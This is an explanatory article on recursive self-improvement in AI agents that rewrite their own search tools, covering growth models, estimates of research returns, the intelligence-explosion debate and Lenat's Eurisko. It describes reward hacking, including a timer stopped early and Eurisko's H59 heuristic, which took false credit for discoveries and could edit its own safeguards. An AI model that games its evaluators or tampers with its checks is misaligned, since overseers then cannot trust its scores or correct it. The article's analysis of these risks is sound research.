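# Recursive self-improvement in AI systems that build their own search tools

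## What a search tool is and what it means for one to improve itself

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system changes itself in ways that improve its ability to make further changes. The idea is decades older than any system that could attempt it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines.

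Present systems do something much narrower. Most leave the underlying language model unchanged and rewrite the code around it, including the search tool. A search tool is a program that looks for good solutions by proposing candidates, testing them and choosing which to build on. A better search tool finds good solutions sooner, and it can also be used to look for an even better search tool. It is an open question whether repeating this process makes improvement speed up or eventually level off.

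"Search" here means exploring possible solutions, as a chess program explores possible moves. Document retrieval is one special case, where the candidates are documents and the test is relevance. Retrieval can also be part of a wider search. *EvoDuet* (2026), a system for scientific discovery, puts web documents into the prompt from which a language model writes its next candidate solution. The system can reuse stored documents, fetch new ones or skip this step.

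### The four parts of a search tool

As a made-up example, suppose an agent receives a program that sorts ten million numbers in 10 seconds, $20 to spend on computing, and an instruction to make the program faster. The agent writes three new versions. One takes 8 seconds, one takes 9, and one crashes. A few edits bring the 8-second version down to 6 seconds, and the agent keeps working from that version until the money runs out. It then returns the fastest version that still sorts correctly.

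The language model that writes these drafts is the base model. Its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change while the agent works. The harness is the code, prompts, tools and memory around the model that let it carry out a job. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, call the harness a "scaffold" and note that changes to it are usually faster and easier to undo than changes to the weights. The search tool is part of the harness. Its four jobs are proposing, choosing, evaluating and remembering, and an agent with access to the code could rewrite how the tool does any of them.

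The search tool uses the base model to propose candidates. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at the company Weco AI. The agent used at the start of those experiments has three operators for proposing candidates: one drafts new ideas, one debugs a broken version and one refines a promising version. In the sorting example, a rewrite might add an operator that merges two partly successful sorters, or change the drafting prompt to ask for code suited to a particular processor.

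The search policy is the rule for choosing which candidate to work on next. The Weco agent started with a greedy policy, which always edits the best version so far. Under that rule, every later sorter descends from the 8-second draft, and the 9-second draft, which may have had more room for improvement, is never edited. *AIRA_2* (2026) instead ranks all its candidates and picks high-ranking ones more often. One agent in *FML-bench* (2026), a comparison of research agents, picks its next parent from an archive of top programs 70% of the time, at random 20% of the time, and with odds proportional to score the remaining 10%. An agent could adjust those percentages or replace the rule entirely.

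The evaluator is the test or measurement that gives a candidate its score, here a correctness check and a timer. An agent could improve the evaluator by timing each sorter five times and taking the median, so that one lucky run counts for less. It could also make every sorter look fast by stopping the timer early. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing better at what the score was meant to measure. The risk of reward hacking is a good reason to prevent the agent from changing the final timer, even if it can change the rough checks it runs along the way.

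Remembering covers both what the tool stores and what it shows the base model. The early Weco agent put the full history of attempts into every drafting and refining prompt, so the prompts kept growing and each call cost more than the last. A rewrite of the tool could replace the history with a short summary and a warning that the last three multithreaded sorters crashed.

*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the same cycle. A database *D* holds every candidate so far with its score and logs. A search strategy *S* reads *D* and returns three things: a parent to modify, the kind of change to make (a small refinement, a structural redesign or anything at all), and optionally some other candidates as inspiration. The base model turns these into a new candidate *x′*, the evaluator returns its score *s′* and logs *a′*, and all three are added to *D* as one entry. *S* therefore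 covers choosing and some of proposing. All of this is ordinary code and text, which a coding agent can edit, and that matters more than exactly where the parts are divided.

The parts also limit one another. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that Toledo and colleagues gave research agents more sophisticated search policies but kept an existing set of operators, and found only marginal benefits. The operators seemed to be a key bottleneck. A better rule for choosing which sorter to edit won't help much if the edits are poor.

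### A better solution, a better search tool, a better improver

When the sorter's running time drops from 10 seconds to 6, the agent has found a better solution, but its search tool may be unchanged.

Suppose a program proposes a rewrite of the search tool, and the new version speeds up sorters, parsers and image filters using half the resources the old one needed. The new version is a better search tool, and the program that proposed it is the improver. The improver may be a separate program or the search tool itself. It becomes a better improver if it can produce larger gains in search tools than before, or the same gains with fewer resources.

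"Self-improvement" can describe several different things, which is partly why people often confuse them. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, distinguish them using the example of a robot that learns to grasp. If the robot updates its grip from failed attempts, it grasps better. If the system detects that its practice data contain too few slips and changes how it collects practice from then on, it has changed the process that produces grasping skill. Testing whether the changed process trains better robots requires a separate experiment. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds the question of whether an improved improver gets better at improving itself.

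None of these achievements guarantees the next. A lucky draft can produce a 6-second sorter with no change to the search tool. A search tool that is excellent at speeding up code may be mediocre at redesigning search tools, where each test is slower, noisier and much more expensive. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, say of the field as a whole that a system can keep producing stronger agents without improving the procedure that produces them. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar distinction by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, between "weak" self-improvement, which happens inside a fixed framework and has diminishing returns, and "strong" self-improvement, in which the system gets better at improving itself.

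A direct way to test whether an improver has got better is to give the old and new versions identical copies of one search tool and the same budget, then compare the results. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call this a swap test, and they looked for it in 114 studies of self-improving systems. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points at a matched budget. In the other 22, it is hard to tell whether the improver got better or started from a better system.

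### Inner, outer and closed loops

The search for a faster sorter is an inner loop, a search for solutions to an ordinary task. The agent looks at earlier sorters and their times, then proposes another sorter. An outer loop searches for a better agent or search tool to run the inner loop. It works the same way, with an improver that looks at earlier agents and their grades, then proposes another agent.

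Timing a sorter takes seconds, but grading an agent takes much more time and money because the agent has to run whole inner loops on several tasks, preferably more than once, since a single run might be lucky. If an outer loop costs $5,000 and finds a search tool that saves $15 per task, it pays for itself only after about 330 tasks.

An outer loop is closed when the improved program becomes the improver for the next round. Many outer loops are not closed in this sense. In the main run of AIDE², built by Srikanth and colleagues, each accepted agent is the one edited in the next round, but the same agent does the editing throughout. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed loop, in which a coding agent edits its own code and the edited agent may later make the next edit. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, use the term differently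 and call a loop closed when no human reviews the changes. A loop can meet the first definition without meeting the second, since a person could approve every edit while each improved agent becomes the next improver.

Even a closed loop usually leaves a good deal fixed, most importantly the base model. Zhang and colleagues froze theirs because training a new one takes so much computation, although they think an agent could in principle rewrite its own training code. AIDE² also kept its models fixed, one for each loop, and gave every agent the same dollar budget per task so that none could score higher just by spending more. It kept the final grading on hidden data so the agents could not tune their answers to it. Both systems also fixed the outermost procedure, which chooses the agent to build on next. Such systems can therefore improve how they use a given model under a given test, but they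 cannot make gains that would need a stronger model.

### Why current systems test changes instead of proving them

*Gödel Machines*, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), proposes the strictest test for whether a program should accept a rewrite of itself. A Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is useful.

The machine starts with two pieces of software. One works on the task. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the machine's initial code and a utility function. The utility function is a formula that scores success and deducts for computing time. The proof searcher looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds one, the machine runs that rewrite, which may replace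 any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

If the machine left its code alone, it would keep looking for other rewrites. The proof therefore has to show that making the present rewrite is better than waiting for a better one. This is how Schmidhuber could establish that every accepted rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources. The proof also has to account for all the later rewrites this one would affect, so whether the improver got better is not a separate problem.

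The difficulty is finding the proofs. Some should be easy to find, such as Schmidhuber's example of a proof that a change would double the speed of one of the machine's subroutines while using a negligible share of the machine's lifetime. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system powerful enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Even with unlimited computing, the machine must therefore skip improvements that it cannot prove are beneficial, and with limited computing it must also skip those it cannot prove in time.

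For agents that run on language models, proving that a change is an improvement becomes impractical well before Gödel's theorem sets a limit. One can prove that one sorting method needs fewer comparisons than another, but nobody knows how to prove that a reworded prompt will make a language model write faster sorters, because nobody has usable axioms for what the model will write. Zhang and colleagues give the example of extra tools for a coding agent, such as a test runner, which seem helpful but can confuse the agent if they were tuned to a different setup. So they dropped the proof and kept the self-editing. The agent is changed, then scored on a set of coding problems. Earlier programs that edited their own search methods, from Eurisko to STOP, also judged changes by results rather than proof.

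This makes self-improvement possible in practice, but with a much weaker guarantee. A test covers only the tasks that someone ran, its result depends partly on luck, and it doesn't cover later rewrites. To bridge that gap, Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with better coding scores will also be better at modifying itself, since modifying itself is a coding job. That seems reasonable, but it can fail. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes later work in which an agent's current score didn't match how productive its descendants were.

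### One gain, a run of gains, and acceleration

Suppose it costs $60 for the sorting agent's search tool to bring a standard set of slow programs up to a target speed. An outer loop finds a rewrite of the tool that does the same for $45, then finds no further improvement in fifty more attempts. This is a one-off gain, which may be valuable, but a single good rewrite could be a fluke or the only easy fix there was.

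If the cost falls from $60 to $45, then $39, then $37, that is a run of gains. AIDE² produced such a run, with seven accepted rewrites in eight days. A run shows that the loop can find improvements repeatedly, but not that progress is accelerating. In this made-up example, the cuts shrink from 25% to 13% to 5%. An improver that never changed could produce the same curve just by continuing to try.

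Acceleration means that earlier rounds make each new round yield a larger proportional gain per unit of time or money. If every round costs the same, a fall from $60 to $54 to $43 to $30 would fit, since the cuts grow from 10% to about 20% and then 30%. Steady cuts of 10% would also fit if each round took less time or money than the one before.

The words "because of the earlier rounds" matter because the curve may bend upward for other reasons, such as engineers swapping in a newer base model before round three. One check is to run the original improver alongside, with the same model and budget, and see whether it falls behind. The audit by Chen and colleagues sets a higher standard for claims that gains compound. It requires repeated swap tests in which the newer improver's advantage keeps growing, with the total cost reported. Even a growing advantage has to increase faster than the difficulty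 of finding the next improvement, a condition that can be expressed mathematically.

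## When a self-improving search would accelerate

A better search tool speeds up the next round of improvement only if the improver uses it and the changes that made it better at ordinary tasks also help with rewriting search tools. Some kinds of improvement meet these conditions more easily than others.

### How one round's gain could help the next

The simplest gain is a cheaper step, such as a call to the base model with a shorter prompt. If the improver runs on the same code, its own calls get cheaper too, so a fixed budget buys more drafts of new search tools in the next round. The saving depends on how much of the budget is spent on these calls. If a sorting agent spends $18 of its $20 on them, halving their price cuts its bill to $11. An improver that spends $4,500 of its $5,000 on running test programs and the rest on calls would save only $250, or 5%.

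A better search policy needs fewer steps, though each step takes as much compute as before. For example, the old rule might edit forty sorters to reach a target speed, and the new one twenty. The improver benefits only if the same rule also picks well among search tools, which is harder. A rule choosing among sorters may have hundreds of reliable scores to work with, but in an outer loop, where it chooses among search tools, it may have only a few dozen noisy ones. A rule that needs several hundred scores to become useful would not help there.

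Memory helps by preventing repeated failures. If a third of an agent's attempts repeat something that has already failed, perfect memory gives it 50% more useful attempts for the same money. But that gain comes only once, because afterwards there are no repeats left to remove. Memory keeps contributing only if each round adds lessons that the next round would otherwise have to relearn. The lessons also have to stay true. "Merging two sorters never works" might be true of sorters in general, or only of a clumsy merging operator that the agent has since replaced. A note about sorters is also of little use to an improver, which needs records of what went wrong with earlier rewrites of the search tool.

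A gain on ordinary tasks speeds up the loop only to the extent that it carries over to improving the tool. If a rewrite doubles a tool's efficiency both on ordinary tasks and at improving itself, the whole gain carries over. If its efficiency at improving itself rises only 1.4 times, about half the gain carries over, measured on a logarithmic scale. If nothing carries over, the tool gets better at ordinary tasks such as sorting, but the next round of improvement is no faster than the last.

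The search can also accelerate only if the loop is closed, meaning that an improved agent takes charge of the search. The loop was not closed in the main run of AIDE², so the run could not have sped up even if improvements had carried over completely. Srikanth and colleagues tested a closed loop separately, in an "ignition test".

### The growth model

Economists have a standard equation for how research raises efficiency, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software, among other things. It can take this form:

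dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · R^λ

A is a search tool's efficiency, or how much it achieves per dollar. R is the research effort going toward improving the tool at a given moment, dA/dt is how fast A is rising, and k is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes the returns to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort gives only about 1.4 times the progress, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the percentage gain from the same effort.

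Acceleration is about percentage gains, so the relevant quantity is the proportional growth rate. Dividing both sides by A gives this rate as k · R^λ / A^β. If the improver and its budget never change, R stays constant while A keeps rising, so the growth rate falls whenever β is above zero.

Suppose the tool improves itself, the budget stays fixed and carry-over is complete. A tool that is twice as efficient then does twice as much research per dollar, so R grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

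The returns parameter, r, is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is exactly 1, every doubling of efficiency takes equally long, so efficiency grows exponentially. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers double efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the second needs 6 papers, which takes two researchers 3 months, and the third needs 18, which takes four researchers 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

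Progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency needs less than twice as much work as the one before, because the workforce also doubles each time. For example, if the first doubling takes 2 months and the number of papers needed grows by a factor of 1.5 each time, the second doubling takes 1.5 months, and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. These intervals add up to 8 months, at which point efficiency in the model is infinite. That is impossible, so the model must stop applying some time before then.

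When gains on ordinary tasks carry over only partly to the improver, r has to be higher for progress to accelerate. If every doubling on ordinary tasks gives the improver only half a doubling, r has to exceed 2 instead of 1. More money lowers the required r. Erdil and colleagues show that in an economy that reinvests its output in capital, growth can accelerate with r below 1, because capital is growing too. A search tool whose earnings could pay for more computers would be in a similar position.

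The same question is easier to see in a loop that runs in separate rounds, each using the same amount of resources. Gains can be measured in points, where each point is a compounded 1% rise in efficiency. If the first round gains 10 points and each later round gains 0.7 times as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 7, 4.9, 3.4 and so on. Their total stays below 10 / (1 − 0.7), or about 33 points, so the tool never becomes more than about 1.4 times as efficient as it was at the start. If each gain is instead 1.1 times the last, the total grows without limit, and the first ten rounds add about 159 points, making the tool nearly five times as efficient. If every round gains the same 10 points, growth is steady but does not accelerate.

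The 33-point ceiling is a stricter limit than an r below 1 in the growth model, where doublings get slower but never stop. A loop with r below 1 can therefore still improve a great deal without accelerating. Forethought gives the example of r = 0.7 with a first doubling that takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about thirtyfold in just under a year.

### Why testing limits the speed of the loop

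In the growth model, a more efficient tool does proportionally more research. One reason this can fail is that an improver also has to run the candidates it thinks of.

Suppose half the cost of each step goes on proposing a candidate and half on running it. If proposals become free and instant, the running cost remains, so the whole step becomes only twice as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If testing takes a share *e* of the original cost and proposing becomes *s* times cheaper, the total speed-up is:

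1 / (e + (1 − e)/s)

When *e* is one half, making proposals ten times faster speeds up the step by a factor of 1.8. Testing then takes 91% of the remaining time, so another tenfold improvement in proposing adds little. If testing took 90% of the time to begin with, reducing proposal time to zero would speed up the step by only 11%. Outer loops are likely to be closer to this second case because agents take a long time to grade.

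This limit applies to the resources each step takes, so an improver can get round it by taking fewer steps. It can also reduce the resources used for testing, for example by trying each new agent on three tasks and running the other twenty only if it does well. In an outer loop the candidates are search tools, and a faster one could take fewer resources to test, depending on the grading rules. With a fixed budget per task, as in AIDE², a more efficient agent can take just as many resources to grade. If the loop instead ended each test when the agent reached a target score, testing would take fewer resources as the agents improved.

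Small-scale tests can also lead a search to reject the best ideas. In the Forethought podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss algorithms that help only at large scale, such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models. An automated researcher that can run only small experiments might try such an idea, see no benefit and drop it. Similarly, an outer loop that only ever tests search policies with fifty candidates could drop one that needs a thousand before its archive becomes useful.

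Smaller gains take more testing to detect because scores are noisy. Suppose an outer loop grades each search tool on 100 pass-or-fail tasks, and a typical tool passes half of them. Chance alone will commonly move a score by 5 percentage points. If the loop tries fifty rewrites that make no difference, the highest-scoring one will land about 11 points above its true level on average. If the loop adopts that rewrite, it has used up a round without improving the tool.

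More tests would fix this, but detecting a gain half as large with the same confidence takes about four times as many. If each gain is 0.7 times the last, the number of tests needed roughly doubles every round. The earlier example was too optimistic because it assumed that every round uses the same resources.

The last problem is running out of things to improve. No program can sort ten million numbers without reading them, so the sorting time can't fall to zero however good the search is. A search tool built around a frozen base model has some limit too, although nobody knows where it is. Near a limit, the difficulty of finding improvements grows much faster than before, so β rises and r falls. A loop might accelerate for a while and then level off. It could start again if someone widened the search, for example by letting the agent change how the base model is trained.

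### Estimates for chess engines and SAT solvers

Chess engines are useful for estimating r because they are search programs that people have improved for decades. Stockfish's development also resembles an outer loop. Programmers propose changes to this leading open-source engine, and a testing platform called Fishtest plays the new version against the old one to see whether it is stronger.

Erdil and colleagues used Stockfish's records from 2013 to 2024. They converted its Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, into efficiency, counting about 99 Elo points as a doubling. They measured research effort by the number of tests that Fishtest completed each day. From 255 measurements of efficiency, they estimated β at 0.48 and λ at 0.39, which gives r = 0.825. This estimate is below 1, but its standard error is 0.15, so the true value could be above 1. The low λ means that, in this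 model, doubling the number of tests made progress only about 30% faster.

The result depends heavily on the method. A quicker way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and its testing 23%, which gives 2.4, well above the threshold. Erdil and colleagues think this figure is misleading. The shortcut works when efficiency and effort have both been growing exponentially for a long time, and it can be badly wrong when λ is small, as it seems to be here. Stockfish's progress was also uneven, with a large jump in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

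Even the more careful estimate has a problem with cause and effect, because progress may also lead volunteers to run more tests. The number of tests helped explain progress (p = 0.004), but when Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80% of the data, it predicted the rest only slightly better than a model in which testing had no effect.

The estimate is much higher for SAT solvers, which look for a way to set true-or-false variables so that a logical formula comes out true. This problem arises in checking chip designs and in scheduling. Erdil and colleagues estimate r at 3.5, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 6.9. This is their only software estimate whose whole range is above 1, and it would be strong evidence for acceleration if the data were good.

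The data are thin, though. The estimate assumes that solvers doubled in efficiency every two years from 1997 to 2018. Erdil and colleagues based this on the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and one sentence in the abstract of a 2020 paper, where Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider wrote that better algorithms had at least as much impact as better hardware. To measure effort, Erdil and colleagues counted the people who had published papers on the subject. Dividing the growth rates gives an r of 4.2, which implies that the number of authors grew by only about 8% a year. The high value of r therefore depends on a rough guess about solver efficiency and on slow growth in the number of authors.

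They used the same method in three other fields:

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

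Each row uses a single average growth rate, so we can't check whether the growth model describes the field. The ranges also leave out some of the uncertainty, because they are calculated as if the model and the author count were correct. The number of authors is a poor measure of effort in machine learning, where researchers have also been using much more computing power for their experiments. If some of the progress came from the extra computing power, the calculation wrongly attributes it to the authors, and r is too high.

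Stockfish deserves the most weight because it has by far the best data and most closely resembles a search tool under repeated testing. Its estimated r is so close to 1 that the true value could be above or below 1. The estimates show how quickly search programs and other software got harder to improve. But people did most of the research in all these fields, so the estimates can't show how much of a gain in a program's efficiency would carry over to its ability to improve itself.

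### The debate about a software intelligence explosion

The same equation is central to a larger argument about whether AI research as a whole would speed up once AI systems could do all of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* framed this in terms of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. His main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection put roughly steady pressure on our ancestors, and their brains and abilities grew a great deal with no obvious sign that improvements were running out. He argued that a system which also got better at making improvements should do better still. But there is no agreed unit for measuring the gap between an ape's intelligence and a human's, so it's hard to say whether the returns were shrinking.

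Economic data are less encouraging. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the number of US researchers with total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. From 1948 to 2014, research effort grew by about 5.2% a year and productivity by only 1.4%. If λ is 1, their results imply an r of about 0.32, which is far too low for acceleration.

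Erdil and colleagues got a similar number, 0.25, from the same data but doubt that it means much. Researchers and productivity both rose so smoothly that 66 years of data separate λ from β only about as well as three independent observations would. The data don't even establish that the number of researchers affected productivity. An economy also includes farms, hospitals and shops, where improvements may spread much more slowly than in software.

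This is why Forethought looks at software on its own. Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI systems took over all research on AI software while the supply of chips stayed fixed. They estimate that the efficiency of AI software has been doubling about every six months, and that full automation might cut this to a month or two. Whether progress would then keep getting faster depends on r. They think r is probably above 1, mainly because of the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and preliminary work that suggested a similar or higher value for language models. They acknowledge that the vision estimate measures how much compute it takes to train a system, while the feedback loop in their example depends on how much it takes to run one.

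*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for Epoch AI, argues that the data and the model are too weak to settle this. A count of papers on language models leaves out research in neighbouring fields that language models rely on, such as the computer vision work that led to residual connections. The growth model also has no limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers it allows almost unlimited progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

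Ho and Whitfill's most important objection is about computing power. Research takes experiments as well as thought, and if the number of chips is fixed, a million extra AI researchers have to share the same machines. They work through this with figures from OpenAI. From 2022 to 2025, its spending on computing grew at a continuously compounded rate of 1.3 a year, and its staff at 0.85. Based on computing's share of the money spent, they guess that it accounts for about two thirds of research input, which means total input grew at about 1.15. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, and dividing that by the growth in input gives an r of roughly 0.96.

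That figure describes a period when staff and computing were both growing. With computing fixed, only the remaining third of the input can grow, so the effective returns fall to a third of r, or about 0.32. The same correction lowers all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below 1, including those based on counting papers. As with incomplete carry-over, a tool that doubles in efficiency gives the research process only a third of a doubling, so r would have to exceed 3 for the search to accelerate.

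There are two main replies to this. First, careful thought can replace some experiments, since a good researcher learns more from one well-designed run than a bad researcher does from ten. Second, as Forethought points out, better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more of them. If the compute needed for a useful experiment fell as quickly as efficiency rose, the number of experiments would grow along with the number of researchers and the correction would disappear.

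Whether a self-improving search would accelerate depends on how large an experiment has to be to be useful. If small runs are enough, a more efficient lab can do many more of them. If researchers have to test their ideas at close to the scale of the largest current models, they will use up the computing power they save on bigger runs. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each researcher achieves.

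Unlike AI research as a whole, a loop that rewrites only a search tool doesn't have to train a new model in every round. Training could take months, and Forethought treats it as a second major obstacle. A rewritten search tool is ready to use at once. But with the base model frozen, there is much less to improve, so the good ideas may run out sooner. The computing problem also remains, because every rewrite still needs testing. Such a loop seems more likely to accelerate briefly than to keep accelerating for long.

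In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, who led the work on estimating r and is now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Their main disagreement was over a software-only explosion, in which a fixed pool of computing and roughly fixed data might produce about ten years of progress in six months (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil put the chance of this in the next three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

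Erdil's number is striking because most of the central estimates in *Estimating Idea Production* are above 1, which, taken at face value, would make an explosion the likely result of full automation. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify much confidence, which fits the paper's own warnings about its data. Erdil also expects automation to take longer, with a median date of 2040 for full automation, while Kokotajlo thinks AI research itself is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. In an earlier discussion, Erdil expected it to take 30 to 35 years or more for AI to drive substantial economic growth, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. That forecast was about growth rather than full automation, so the two dates don't show exactly how far Erdil's views have moved.

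Patel has become more confident, predicting in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI systems will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Part of the case is that AI is already speeding up work at Anthropic, although Salvaggio notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the company redacted the evidence that the outside evaluators had found most useful. This kind of speed-up could happen whether r is above or below 1. It shows that AI makes research faster, but the disagreement is about whether faster research then speeds up research further. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), for example, Lambert expects at least a year of rapid progress and agrees that self-improvement is real, but doesn't expect it to lead to a fast takeoff.

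More detailed models don't make up for the shortage of evidence. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, tries to estimate the size and speed of an explosion. One reader objected that half the inputs to one of their estimates were guesses by five AI lab employees, and worried that the formal presentation would make the results look better supported than they are. Crude estimates can still be useful if people remember how crude they are, as the same reader accepted.

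## The first programs that improved their own search: Eurisko, learned optimizers and STOP

Estimates of r come mostly from cases where people improved software. A few programs were also built to improve their own search, the first more than forty years ago, and they had many of the problems today's agents have.

### Eurisko's rules for finding new rules

Eurisko grew out of an earlier program, the Automated Mathematician (AM), which Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctoral thesis at Stanford University. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what to try next. One heuristic was to look for examples of any new concept, and another was to study the inverse of any interesting function. Using such rules, AM got from sets to numbers, addition and multiplication, and then to divisors and primes. After about 200 discoveries, it began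 to produce fewer good concepts. Their share of its new concepts fell from 62.5% to below 10%, and it started defining things like numbers that are both odd and even, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984).

Lenat blamed the heuristics, which were written for sets and gave poor guidance about numbers. Adding a few new ones by hand helped slightly. In 1976 he began work on Eurisko, which was supposed to find new heuristics for itself, just as AM had found new mathematical concepts.

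Eurisko stores every concept as a "unit", a record with named fields called slots (Lenat, *EURISKO*, 1983). In a war game, for example, the unit for an energy gun has slots for the type of weapon, the damage it does and its Worth, a score from 0 to 1000. Heuristics are also units, with slots for their conditions, actions, creator and past results. Because heuristics and energy guns have the same format, a rule such as "if something has often succeeded, try a more general version" can apply to both.

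The program worked through lists of tasks in order of priority. For each task, it collected the relevant heuristics, ran them, and recorded what they produced and how long they took. It raised the Worth of units that led to useful results and lowered the Worth of those that wasted time. The energy gun's Worth fell from 500 to 100 after many simulated battles in which cheap armor made ships immune to it.

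Lenat gives an example of Eurisko editing its own heuristics. A heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, so another heuristic created the task of generalizing it. Eurisko changed an AND to an OR in H12's quick test for relevance. The new version passed the quick test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Most of these rules were likely to be too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each only some of the time and kept records. Two survived, one in a modified form.

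This was a closed loop, since a new heuristic could help produce the next one, but it was slow. Lenat found that testing a heuristic took about ten times as much work as testing an ordinary concept, because one trial could require creating and testing a dozen concepts. Eurisko could also edit the code that controlled its main loop, but every attempt caused bugs.

### The fleet tournaments, and how much of the work was Lenat's

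Eurisko's most famous success was in a tournament for the science-fiction war game Traveller. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships. Each ship involved about 50 design choices, and the game had well over 100 pages of rules. Lenat had never played it. He added 146 units describing the game, and Eurisko began designing fleets and simulating battles between them. After each battle it compared the two fleets and wrote rules that could explain why the winner had won. Those rules limited which designs it tried next. Eurisko simulated some 10,000 battles, according to Johnson, and used 1,300 hours of computing, according to Lenat.

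The starting fleet had 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun, much like the fleets most human players brought. The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost about 50 ships while destroying all 20 of the enemy's. This fleet won the 1981 national championship. The organizers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

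The second win is more interesting as evidence about acceleration. Many of Eurisko's specific design rules no longer applied, but the general ones did, including one that favored nearly extreme designs. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers released the final rules only about a week before the event, which in the first year would have been too little time to find a winning fleet. So what Eurisko had learned seems to have made the next search faster. But Lenat had also learned a lot about the game by then, and neither account describes a run under the new rules without the old heuristics.

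Lenat's simulations of biological evolution come closer to a controlled comparison. Simulated animals hardly improved with random mutations but improved quickly when Eurisko's heuristics guided the mutations, for example by making a change in one trait more likely whenever a related trait changed. Learned rules can evidently make a search much more efficient, but the simulations don't show whether they help the program find even better rules.

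Lenat also did much of the work himself. After about every twelve hours of computing, he read the results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs, and he caught errors that would have wasted enormous amounts of time.

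The 60/40 split is only Lenat's guess, but he had the important job of deciding which changes to the search tool to keep. Ren and colleagues cite Schmidhuber's 1987 objection that Eurisko's success relied heavily on its user to judge results and prune bad heuristics. Without supervision, Eurisko might have kept improving, but more slowly, or it might have filled up with bad rules and stopped improving.

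### The heuristic that took credit for other discoveries

One incident shows why Eurisko needed supervision. A new heuristic, H59, quickly reached a Worth of nearly 999, and Lenat couldn't see why. Whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, and it did nothing else.

This is an early case of reward hacking, and it was hard to fix because heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could change any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually moved a small part of the code into a protected layer that the rest of the program could not modify. Current systems that keep their final grading out of the agent's reach use the same solution.

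Another faulty heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. By luck, it was one of the first heuristics Eurisko deleted.

### Why Eurisko ran down

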